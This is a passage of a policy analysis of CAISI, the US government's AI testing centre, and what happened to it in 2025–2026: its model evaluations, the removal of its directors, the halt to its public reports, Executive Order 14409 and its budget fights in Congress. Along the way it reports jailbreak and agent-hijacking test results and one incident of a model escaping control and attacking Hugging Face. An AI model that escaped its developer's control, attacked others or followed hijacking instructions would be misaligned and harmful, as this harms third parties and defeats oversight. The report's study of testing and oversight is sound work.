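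In CAISI's jailbreak test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A gap that large is unlikely to come from a quirk of the questions, and CAISI's choice of DeepSeek's most secure model for the comparison favoured DeepSeek. However, an 8% rate on one common technique does not prove that the American models were well protected.

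CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated what it judged to be inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did on a set of politically sensitive questions. Downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms, it found, had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Narrative tests were new to the unit, and a later evaluation shows how much their results depend on the set-up. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in several languages. According to NIST, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-speaking user would therefore have encountered the model agreeing with them much less often than the Chinese figure suggests. CAISI had added questions since its DeepSeek evaluation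 and warned readers not to compare the scores directly.

That kind of warning suggests the staff have high standards. They also took care in a 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4. NIST reported that they reproduced one of the developer's own benchmark results to rule out errors in their set-up. Despite the changes in 2025, CAISI could still design a serious test and describe its limits.

### Independence

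In the announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick credited Trump's AI Action Plan, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The findings are evidence of a clear American lead and a serious security problem in the DeepSeek models, but they don't support a general verdict on foreign AI, because CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company.

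The institute had never had much formal independence. It had answered to the Commerce Secretary under Biden too, and it depended on developers' cooperation. Some government direction of its work is also legitimate. A government has good reason to check whether a foreign model its citizens are downloading will leak their passwords, and it can order that test without dictating the result.

Lutnick also gave CAISI a stake in how well American companies do. In his statement, he said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, and by March 2026 supporting the spread of AI through the US economy came first in the list of focus areas that NIST (2026) showed its advisers. Publishing that a leading American model is easy to hijack could work against that job. The 2024 institute had less to lose from such a finding, and it did publish that Claude's safeguards failed. The DeepSeek evaluation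 could not test whether CAISI would do the same, because it used American models as the standard of comparison and they came out ahead.

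## The testing centre in 2026: directors removed and public reports stopped

In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, took over as head of CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Over the next two months White House officials reportedly also had the centre take down an announcement of new testing agreements and stop publishing its evaluations. Its testers kept working at least into the summer. Much of this comes from reporters' anonymous sources, and some parts are better supported than others.

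### A director and an announcement withdrawn

Burns was removed, though accounts differ slightly on how it happened. The Associated Press wrote that the government fired him. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a story by a Wall Street Journal reporter in the Hindustan Times, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign.

The motive is less certain. Some officials thought the removal came from the administration's feud with Anthropic, and Transformer also attributed it partly to antipathy towards the company. Neither account includes an explanation from whoever made the decision. The feud seems a likelier explanation than a legitimate concern about a conflict of interest, which could arise because CAISI tests the models of Anthropic and its rivals. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety that summer,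 so the administration evidently had no general rule against people from frontier developers. However, a director has more say over a test programme than a head of safety does, so a conflict of interest would matter more in that post.

Chris Fall replaced Burns. In May CAISI announced that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, so this would have brought the number of developers to at least five. The Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that White House officials then told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order. Transformer separately noted that the Commerce Department had deleted the section on the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

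Deleting the page removed the official public statement that three of the largest AI companies had agreed to government testing. The deletion alone would not cancel the agreements, and neither article reports that they lapsed. Taking the page down for a few weeks was reasonable if the White House only wanted to avoid advertising arrangements that a new order might change. But Transformer's article, which appeared after Trump had signed the order, doesn't mention the page coming back.

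### How the June order works

Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Tech Policy Press reported that he had shelved an earlier version in May. Before that draft, some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Both the draft and the signed order rule out compulsory licensing or clearance for new models.

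In the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to do two things. They had to create a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers who want to submit models. A submission would go roughly like this:

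1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
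5. The developer releases the model to those partners, and to everyone else whenever it chooses.

Under the actual wording, the government's 30 days with a model come before its release to trusted partners, which may itself come well before the public release. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article based on Axios' reporting, instead describes the 30 days as running up to a model's public presentation. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials had pushed for 14.

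Developers can decline at every step, just as they can decline to let CAISI test a model. The main change is in who runs the process:

| Task | In charge | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Design the cyber tests, the threshold and the voluntary framework | Treasury Secretary, NSA director (for the Pentagon), CISA director (for Homeland Security) | National Cyber Director (for the White House Chief of Staff), the President's science adviser, NIST director (for the Commerce Secretary) |
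| Decide whether a particular model is covered | NSA director | National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA director, other Pentagon representatives |
| Receive access and help to select trusted partners | "The Federal Government", with no agency specified | Nobody specified |

Trump did not mention CAISI in the order. The centre can influence the design of the tests, because the officials in charge have to consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST. It has no written role in deciding whether a particular model is covered, since neither Commerce nor NIST is listed for that decision.

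The consultation also changed between the two versions. In May the drafters went directly to the director of NIST, as BGR pointed out, and in June Trump made the Commerce Secretary the intermediary. This gave NIST a cabinet member who could argue its case, but who could also choose which of its arguments to pass on.

There are good reasons to give the NSA a large role. The threshold concerns hacking, which the NSA knows far more about than a small civilian unit does, and much of what the NSA knows is secret. Its specialists had already helped the testing centre with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new process might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, given the centre's considerable technical expertise.

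However, the order's testing provisions deal only with cyber capabilities. CAISI's mandate also covers biological and chemical weapons, and Trump set up no new process for those. A model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with a pathogen would not count as covered, so the government would still have to rely on voluntary arrangements like CAISI's.

The White House also published a national security memorandum that week. Its section on AI threats mentions security officials but leaves out CAISI, according to the Hindustan Times. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had given the institute its strongest mandate.

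### The halt to publication

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in her statement, which praised Cairncross and described Trump's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort".

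In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Who gave the instruction to stop, and why, is less certain than the halt itself. Some officials took it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. Some were upset because they thought Trump's order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group.

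Trump's order makes the new cyber benchmarks classified, but it doesn't mention CAISI's own reports or require the centre to stop publishing them. The halt conflicts with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, but the Hindustan Times doesn't report one, and the Associated Press found no sign that publication had continued.

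Keeping test results secret is easier to defend in 2026 than it was in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed the harder hacking tasks, so its published results gave attackers very little. By June 2026, models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. A detailed report on such a model could help a criminal choose which model to use and judge how much human help it would need.

That is a good reason to withhold some cyber results, but a weak reason to withhold all results. CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, for example, mostly help the people whose agents are at risk. A company choosing a model for its email assistant needs to know how often the model follows malicious instructions. CAISI could publish those rates without publishing the attacks. It could also keep its test questions private, as it did for some benchmarks in 2025.

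The halt also took away the centre's main means of putting pressure on developers. It made it harder for outside researchers to judge whether CAISI's conclusions were sound, because the published evaluations had shown which models it compared and how far its testers trusted their own results. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

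Officials had reportedly tied the halt to implementing the order, so it may have been meant as a pause. The order's main deadline for testing passed on 1 August, but the centre was still not publishing in November, about five months into the halt. Implementation can take longer than writing a framework, but neither the Hindustan Times nor the Associated Press gave a date for the halt's end.

### What the testers could still do

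CAISI continued to evaluate models internally and coordinate with other agencies after the halt, according to the Hindustan Times' sources. A few weeks later, two people familiar with its role told Transformer that its frontier model testing and research had continued as they had since the Biden years. The accounts agree, although the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. They suggest that by early July CAISI could still do most of its testing but could no longer inform the public.

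Frontier developers publish a document with each major model, called a model card or system card, which describes how they and others tested it. Transformer also noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both list several vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute had found, but none from CAISI.

The British institute has more than three times as many staff, so it should find more, but its size doesn't easily explain a count of zero for CAISI. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, or it may have spent its time on dangerous capabilities while the British testers worked on safeguards. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that CAISI's testing had got worse. It is better evidence that the public could no longer see the centre's work, because developers' documents were one of the few remaining places where its findings could have appeared.

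There is less evidence about the later months. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has experienced departures" but did not say how many people had left or what jobs they had held. Losing a few experienced testers could seriously damage a unit this small. Outsiders cannot easily measure that damage because the evaluations that would reveal a drop in quality are no longer public.

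### The decisions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In mid-2026 the administration used powers over frontier models that the testing centre, CAISI, had never had. The Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and access to both models closed. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in these actions.

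The centre had relevant information. Someone had reportedly briefed Fall on what Anthropic's technology could do, and his staff seem to have run their own tests days before it went offline. But Politico's list of officials in the early discussions, which Transformer repeats, includes nobody from CAISI or NIST. Three of the seven were on the President's White House staff. The others were Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that had collected developers' reports under Biden's order.

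Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House Chief of Staff, pushed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening its models. Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, argued for terms easier on industry, closer to the views of Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks.

Political appointees can reasonably make such decisions, because blocking a model can cost a company a lot of money and cut off foreign customers, and a technical office has no mandate to weigh those things against security. The worry is that officials may have made the decision without using the test results. Outsiders can't easily tell, because Fall may have told them something in private that changed their minds. Transformer wrote only that the evaluations "seem to have had little influence". The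 article also argues for a stronger CAISI, so its writer had some reason to stress how weak the centre was.

In 2024 the institute could not stop a release, and the government was not blocking American frontier models, so it would also be slightly misleading to say that CAISI had lost influence over these decisions. When the government began blocking models two years later, it gave the decision to other people. Transformer attributes this partly to the law, since nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the centre.

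The law can't be the whole explanation, because the UK AI Security Institute also lacks direct regulatory powers and still appears to have more influence within its government. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Such personal connections take time to build, and in 2026 one CAISI director had four days in the job and another had three months.

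### An acting head and an unpublished framework

*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported on 21 July that Fall had resigned that month after about three months in office. The Associated Press' later account gives no reason for his departure, so it does not support a link to the halt in publication about six weeks earlier. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November. During a dispute over its role, the unit therefore had a leader who was also running an agency of several thousand people.

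The order's deadline came less than two weeks after Bennet's report. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had completed the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

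OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to tportal. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta were still waiting for details of the finished version on the day of a White House briefing in early August. Officials planned to share the criteria for covered models and the method for testing cyber capabilities only with developers and researchers who needed them. One official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

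CAISI's part in the framework is unknown. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner noted that it remained so in mid-October. Semafor reported before the briefing that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and Transformer had earlier written that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary standards. If both predictions were right, the centre's staff may now be doing much of the testing under rules that other agencies wrote.

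Keeping the exact threshold secret makes some sense, because a developer that knew the threshold could train or present a model to score just below it. But the government could reveal nothing about the tests and still explain how to submit a model, which agency would handle it and what happens to a company's confidential data.

A small developer that nobody had briefed would have the most trouble, because it would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. The White House official quoted by Axios said the administration was working with many more companies than the three best-known ones. That helps the companies involved, but it doesn't let researchers or the public check whether the tests are any good.

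### A new name

On 29 September Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications and "non-statutory documents" as far as the law allowed, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), lists 30 September as its revision date.

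CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn. The exact date is unclear, but the Associated Press was using the new name by 8 November and wrote that the centre had used the old one "until recently". The 2025 name change came with a new mandate, but this one seems to have changed little beyond the terminology. The centre had stopped publishing reports months earlier.

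### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It coordinates federal AI policy and reports directly to him and Wiles, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and Sacks takes part from outside the government.

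The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, as *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, in which the Force is supposed to give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report is only advisory. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays from Bloomberg.

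Much of the Force's work is similar to the testing centre's. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, although the centre is still officially industry's main point of contact. The Force has also asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The centre has tested models for cyber and biological risks since 2024.

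The centre's place under the Force is unclear. According to the Hindustan Times' account of the charter, the Force will coordinate with agencies including the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission. The account mentions neither Commerce nor the testing centre, though its list may be incomplete. The White House has released little about the Force.

Kupor's remarks suggest one way the centre could become useful. In an interview on 12 October, he said the government would not simply "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance themselves. Checking claims about a model's behaviour requires people who know how to test models, and the centre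 already employs some. Kupor did not mention the centre in the remarks MeriTalk reported.

### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the conversations. The story establishes only that the centre's officials had received the request and that conversations were continuing, although its headline describes staff as already "reporting to the White House". The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

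Critics fear that political officials could soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money. An informal arrangement probably carries the same risk and is the least likely to bring those benefits. It gives the centre no new powers or secure funding, and outsiders could hardly tell whether an instruction came from Raman or from the White House. But it might change little in practice, because White House officials had been giving the centre instructions since at least May, if the Hindustan Times' sources are right.

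One of those officials, Cairncross, has since lost his post. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* cites a 19 November Axios report that he was leaving after widespread technology outages and a change in the administration's cybersecurity priorities. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported on 23 November that Clayton is filling in because Davies cannot serve in an acting capacity while she waits for confirmation.

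Clayton therefore leads the intelligence community, chairs the Force and holds a post that Trump's June order includes in consultations on covered models. He could probably let the centre publish again more easily than Raman could. But his other jobs give him reasons to favour secrecy, and a White House official's list of his close partners on cybersecurity and AI did not include Commerce.

On 3 December members of the Force met the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. CNA's account describes no role for the testing centre in these checks.

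## The testing centre's budget and the attempts in Congress to raise it

The testing centre lost two directors and its public reports in 2026, but it kept its regular budget. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period the centre took on more work, and a loan that had topped up its budget seems to have ended.

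### Ten million dollars and a loan

Congress set the amount in an explanatory statement, a document that accompanies a spending law and tells agencies how to divide the money. According to the passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST had to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" for the centre. NIST could therefore in principle have given the centre less than $10 million.

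The centre seems to have received slightly more than the amount in the explanatory statement. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing budget at $11 million and all of NIST's AI work in 2026 at $56 million. Both figures are $1 million higher than the statement's, and NIST doesn't explain the difference.

The same document is the best available source on staff, though it doesn't count the centre's employees separately. NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in fiscal 2026, up from 81 in 2025, so the centre must have fewer than 93 permanent staff. Congress also required agencies covered by the 2026 spending law to give 45 days' notice of any layoffs, which gives the centre some protection against a repeat of the 2025 dismissals.

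The loan is harder to confirm. Transformer's estimate of about $15 million for the centre's 2026 funding included half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs this fund to help agencies pay for new technology.

NIST's accounts suggest that the money arrived earlier. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) records a $5.7 million transfer from the GSA for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2024, and the accounts show another of $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. The two transfers total exactly $10 million, and NIST lists none for 2026. The accounts don't link the transfers to the centre, so the match could be a coincidence, but I would be surprised if it were.

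If this was the loan, the centre received $15.7 million in 2024, $14.3 million in 2025 and $10 million in 2026. Its funding would then have fallen by 30% in 2026, although no one had voted for a cut. The effect may have been smaller, because NIST still had the first $5.7 million unspent at the end of fiscal 2024 and could have carried some of the loan into 2026.

### What the administration requested

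Trump's first budget request for NIST, for fiscal 2026, totalled $831.9 million, about 43% less than the agency had received in 2024. It would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 17% and eliminated 556 posts, and it included no increases. NIST wrote that the reductions would let it invest in priorities such as AI.

Congress rejected most of this. In January 2026, the House passed the spending package by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST's total rose to $1.85 billion, although $663 million of that was for local projects that members of Congress had requested. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly.

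In April 2026 the administration requested a much larger budget for the centre, though it still wanted to shrink the agency that houses it. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from NIST, FedScoop and *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026).

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST in total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 |
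| NIST without local projects | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 853.9 | 1,025.2 |
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| All AI work | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 | No separate figure |
| Testing centre | 10 | 10 or 11 | 27 | No separate figure |

The centre was the only part of NIST for which the administration requested a programme increase. In the same document, it proposed cutting quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%. Gates and Szakal give the centre's requested budget as $28 million, not $27 million. They probably included an adjustment of about $0.9 million to the base of NIST's AI budget. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), lists that adjustment separately.

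Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The centre would get 34 new posts, including five AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Pay and benefits would cost about $5.1 million in the first year, and most of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and running costs.

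NIST also estimated that, with the increase the administration had requested from Congress, it would publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. Two months later, administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by the summer. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration wanted. The Senate committee wrote a separate bill, and the two chambers must agree on one text before any increase reaches the centre. On 8 November, more than a month into fiscal 2027, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI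 Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year.

### The comparison with Britain

The UK AI Security Institute has far more money than its American counterpart, but published comparisons differ. The Associated Press wrote that the American centre's budget is about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer wrote that the British institute has almost six times the funding. Multiplying each ratio by the American budget behind it gives the British budget that each article implies:

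| | American budget | British multiple | Implied British budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | $10 million | About 8 | About $80 million |
| Transformer | About $15 million | Almost 6 | A little under $90 million |

The two implied budgets are close. If the Associated Press had counted $15 million for the American centre, its ratio would have been about 5.3 instead of 8. Counting the loan therefore explains most of the difference between the two articles, and rounding or the pound-dollar exchange rate could easily explain the rest.

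One-eighth is the better guide to regular funding, because the centre can't rely on a loan every year. It is probably also the better figure for 2026, if NIST had already received the whole loan by then.

The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre and can still spend roughly twice as much per person. Some of that money may go to outside research, but the institute still has more left for salaries and computing, two of the main costs of testing frontier models.

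### The bill to give the centre a statute

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026. The bill would establish the centre by law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A week later, the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0.

The House Science Committee worked from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which mostly writes the centre's existing work into law. The centre's director would have no power to regulate, but would make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign models, and help NIST write voluntary standards. The evaluations would cover risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

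Some of the provisions bear directly on the centre's troubles in 2026:

- **Leadership.** The Commerce Secretary would have to appoint a qualified director within three months. Nothing in the text would prevent the Secretary from removing that person, so it would not have protected Collin Burns.
- **Access to decisions.** The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This would have given Chris Fall a formal place in at least some of the discussions from which he was reportedly missing.
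- **Publication.** The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, so the White House could probably still press the centre to keep them private.
- **Confidentiality.** The centre could not publish information supplied by a developer without that developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

The confidentiality rule involves a trade-off. Developers have less reason to hand over an unreleased model if a regulator can use what they disclose against them. But under this rule the centre could learn of a serious danger from a company's own documents and be unable to tell the public.

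The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. That is double the centre's recent appropriation but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. Congress could pass the bill and still appropriate only $10 million. The law would expire five years after enactment, so a President who wanted to close the centre would have to wait until then.

By late July the bill was still waiting for a vote in the full House. It must also pass the Senate before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its supporters will have to start again. In September 2024, FedScoop reported, the same committee advanced an earlier bill to authorise the AI Safety Institute, but it never became law.

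### The $100 million amendment

At the committee's meeting, Obernolte proposed raising the authorisation in his own bill to $100 million a year, calling the lower amount "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities, but then withdrew the amendment. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he said it was not yet possible to know exactly how much the centre needed, but that this would be clearer when the bill was ready for the full House.

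Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, instead reports that a procedural rule stopped the amendments before they were formally introduced. Under the rule, a bill cannot allocate an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and the centre's ceiling was $20 million.

The House Science Committee lists the $100 million amendment as offered by Obernolte and withdrawn, as Roll Call and FedScoop reported. Transformer was therefore wrong about the formal steps, at least for this amendment, but its sources may well have been right about the reason. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said he supported a higher figure but wanted to authorise the centre "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". A ceiling that could block the bill later would explain his caution, and why the amendment failed even though its sponsor,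 Babin and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, all wanted more money.

The ceiling is difficult to defend as a check on extravagance, because it was below the President's own request. Such ceilings are reasonable in general, since without them committees could promise large sums that the appropriators had no intention of providing.

Two other withdrawn amendments concerned resources. Lofgren proposed authorising money for the "reimbursement of loans", which probably referred to the Technology Modernization Fund. If the centre has to repay its $10 million loan out of its regular budget, it will have less to spend later. Obernolte proposed removing a limit of 15 on the experts whom the Commerce Secretary could hire outside the normal federal rules on appointments and pay.

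The committee added to the centre's work but left the $20 million unchanged. By voice vote, members accepted amendments on standards for AI agents, on research into explaining how models reach their answers, and on tracking the use of AI to do AI research.

### The Great American AI Act

The $100 million figure also appears in a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte announced in January 2026 and drafted with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would put the centre into law, set rules on frontier model safety, provide for monitoring of AI's effects on workers, and override many state AI laws.

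Under the draft, the centre would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. It would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models, and frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor. According to Transformer, developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

This would be a bigger change than anything in H.R. 9363. The centre would gain authority over the auditors, and through them some influence over developers that now deal with it voluntarily. The draft's main weakness is that a developer could still release its model despite a damning audit.

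Transformer reported that most Democrats found the draft's override of state laws too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The draft's sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. H.R. 9363 leaves out both the override and the auditing system, which probably helped it win every vote in committee.

The centre's place in government is also undecided. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move it elsewhere within the department or make it a separate Commerce agency. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department instead, according to Transformer's sources. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in American products. The Energy Department has national security expertise and supercomputers, but a move could disrupt the centre's small team, which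 depends on its existing relationships with developers.

### Kratsios's testimony

Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser, has supported writing the centre into law since at least January 2026. But at a hearing that month, he wanted it to focus on AI standards, which he said NIST is "really good at", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

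Kratsios emphasised testing more when he returned to the House Science Committee on 22 July. Obernolte asked whether the centre had enough resources, and Kratsios replied that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the government needed an organisation able to recruit them for limited periods.

Obernolte told Kratsios that the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that it had lost control of a model, which then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. FedScoop does not report that Kratsios endorsed the figure, and no published calculation supports it. It would put the centre's budget slightly above the British institute's implied budget, so it is at least plausible for a national testing body.

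### Whether a flat budget is a cut

Neither Congress nor the administration cut the centre's regular budget in cash terms. Inflation reduced its value somewhat. At 3% a year, $10 million in fiscal 2026 bought what about $9.4 million had bought two years earlier. The centre's work also grew, which matters more than the loss to inflation.

The number of American developers with announced testing agreements rose from two in 2024 to five by May 2026, and the centre also had to evaluate Chinese models. An equal split of $10 million among the American developers would provide $5 million to test each one's models in 2024 and $2 million in 2026. This calculation overstates the growing strain on the budget because testers can reuse software and questions across models. But newer models can work on longer and harder tasks, which makes them more expensive to test. NIST cited "rapidly expanding demands"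 on the centre when it asked for more money.

I think the centre lost capacity relative to its work, but that it is misleading to call this a budget cut. The distinction matters for deciding who was responsible. The administration requested more than twice the centre's existing budget for 2027, and Congress had not yet provided the money. The White House also removed a director and reportedly halted publication, but neither step was due to a shortage of money.

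More money would not quickly solve the staffing problem either. NIST had $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38.2 million, although its figures don't show how much of the remainder belonged to the centre. The highest salary in its plan for the 34 new posts is $169,279, which a frontier developer could easily beat. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary pay up to 15 experts as much as the Vice President earns, which may do more to help recruit experienced testers than the extra $10 million.

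## Cuts to independent weapons testing at the Pentagon

Unlike the testing centre, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, DOT&E, has its own statute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still ordered it in May 2025 to cut about three-quarters of its civilian posts. In July 2026 its director removed 25 years of annual reports from the public website.

### Why Congress made the office independent

An officer whose career depends on getting a new tank into production has a reason to prefer easy tests and favourable reports. In the early 1980s newspapers reported one failed weapons test after another, and a bipartisan group of reformers in Congress took up the issue, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) names two weapons scandals, the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the test failures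 of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent testing office, whose director reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress.

In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers fire real munitions at a vehicle or aircraft to see whether it and its crew would survive. The change followed allegations that Army officials had misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Army Times.

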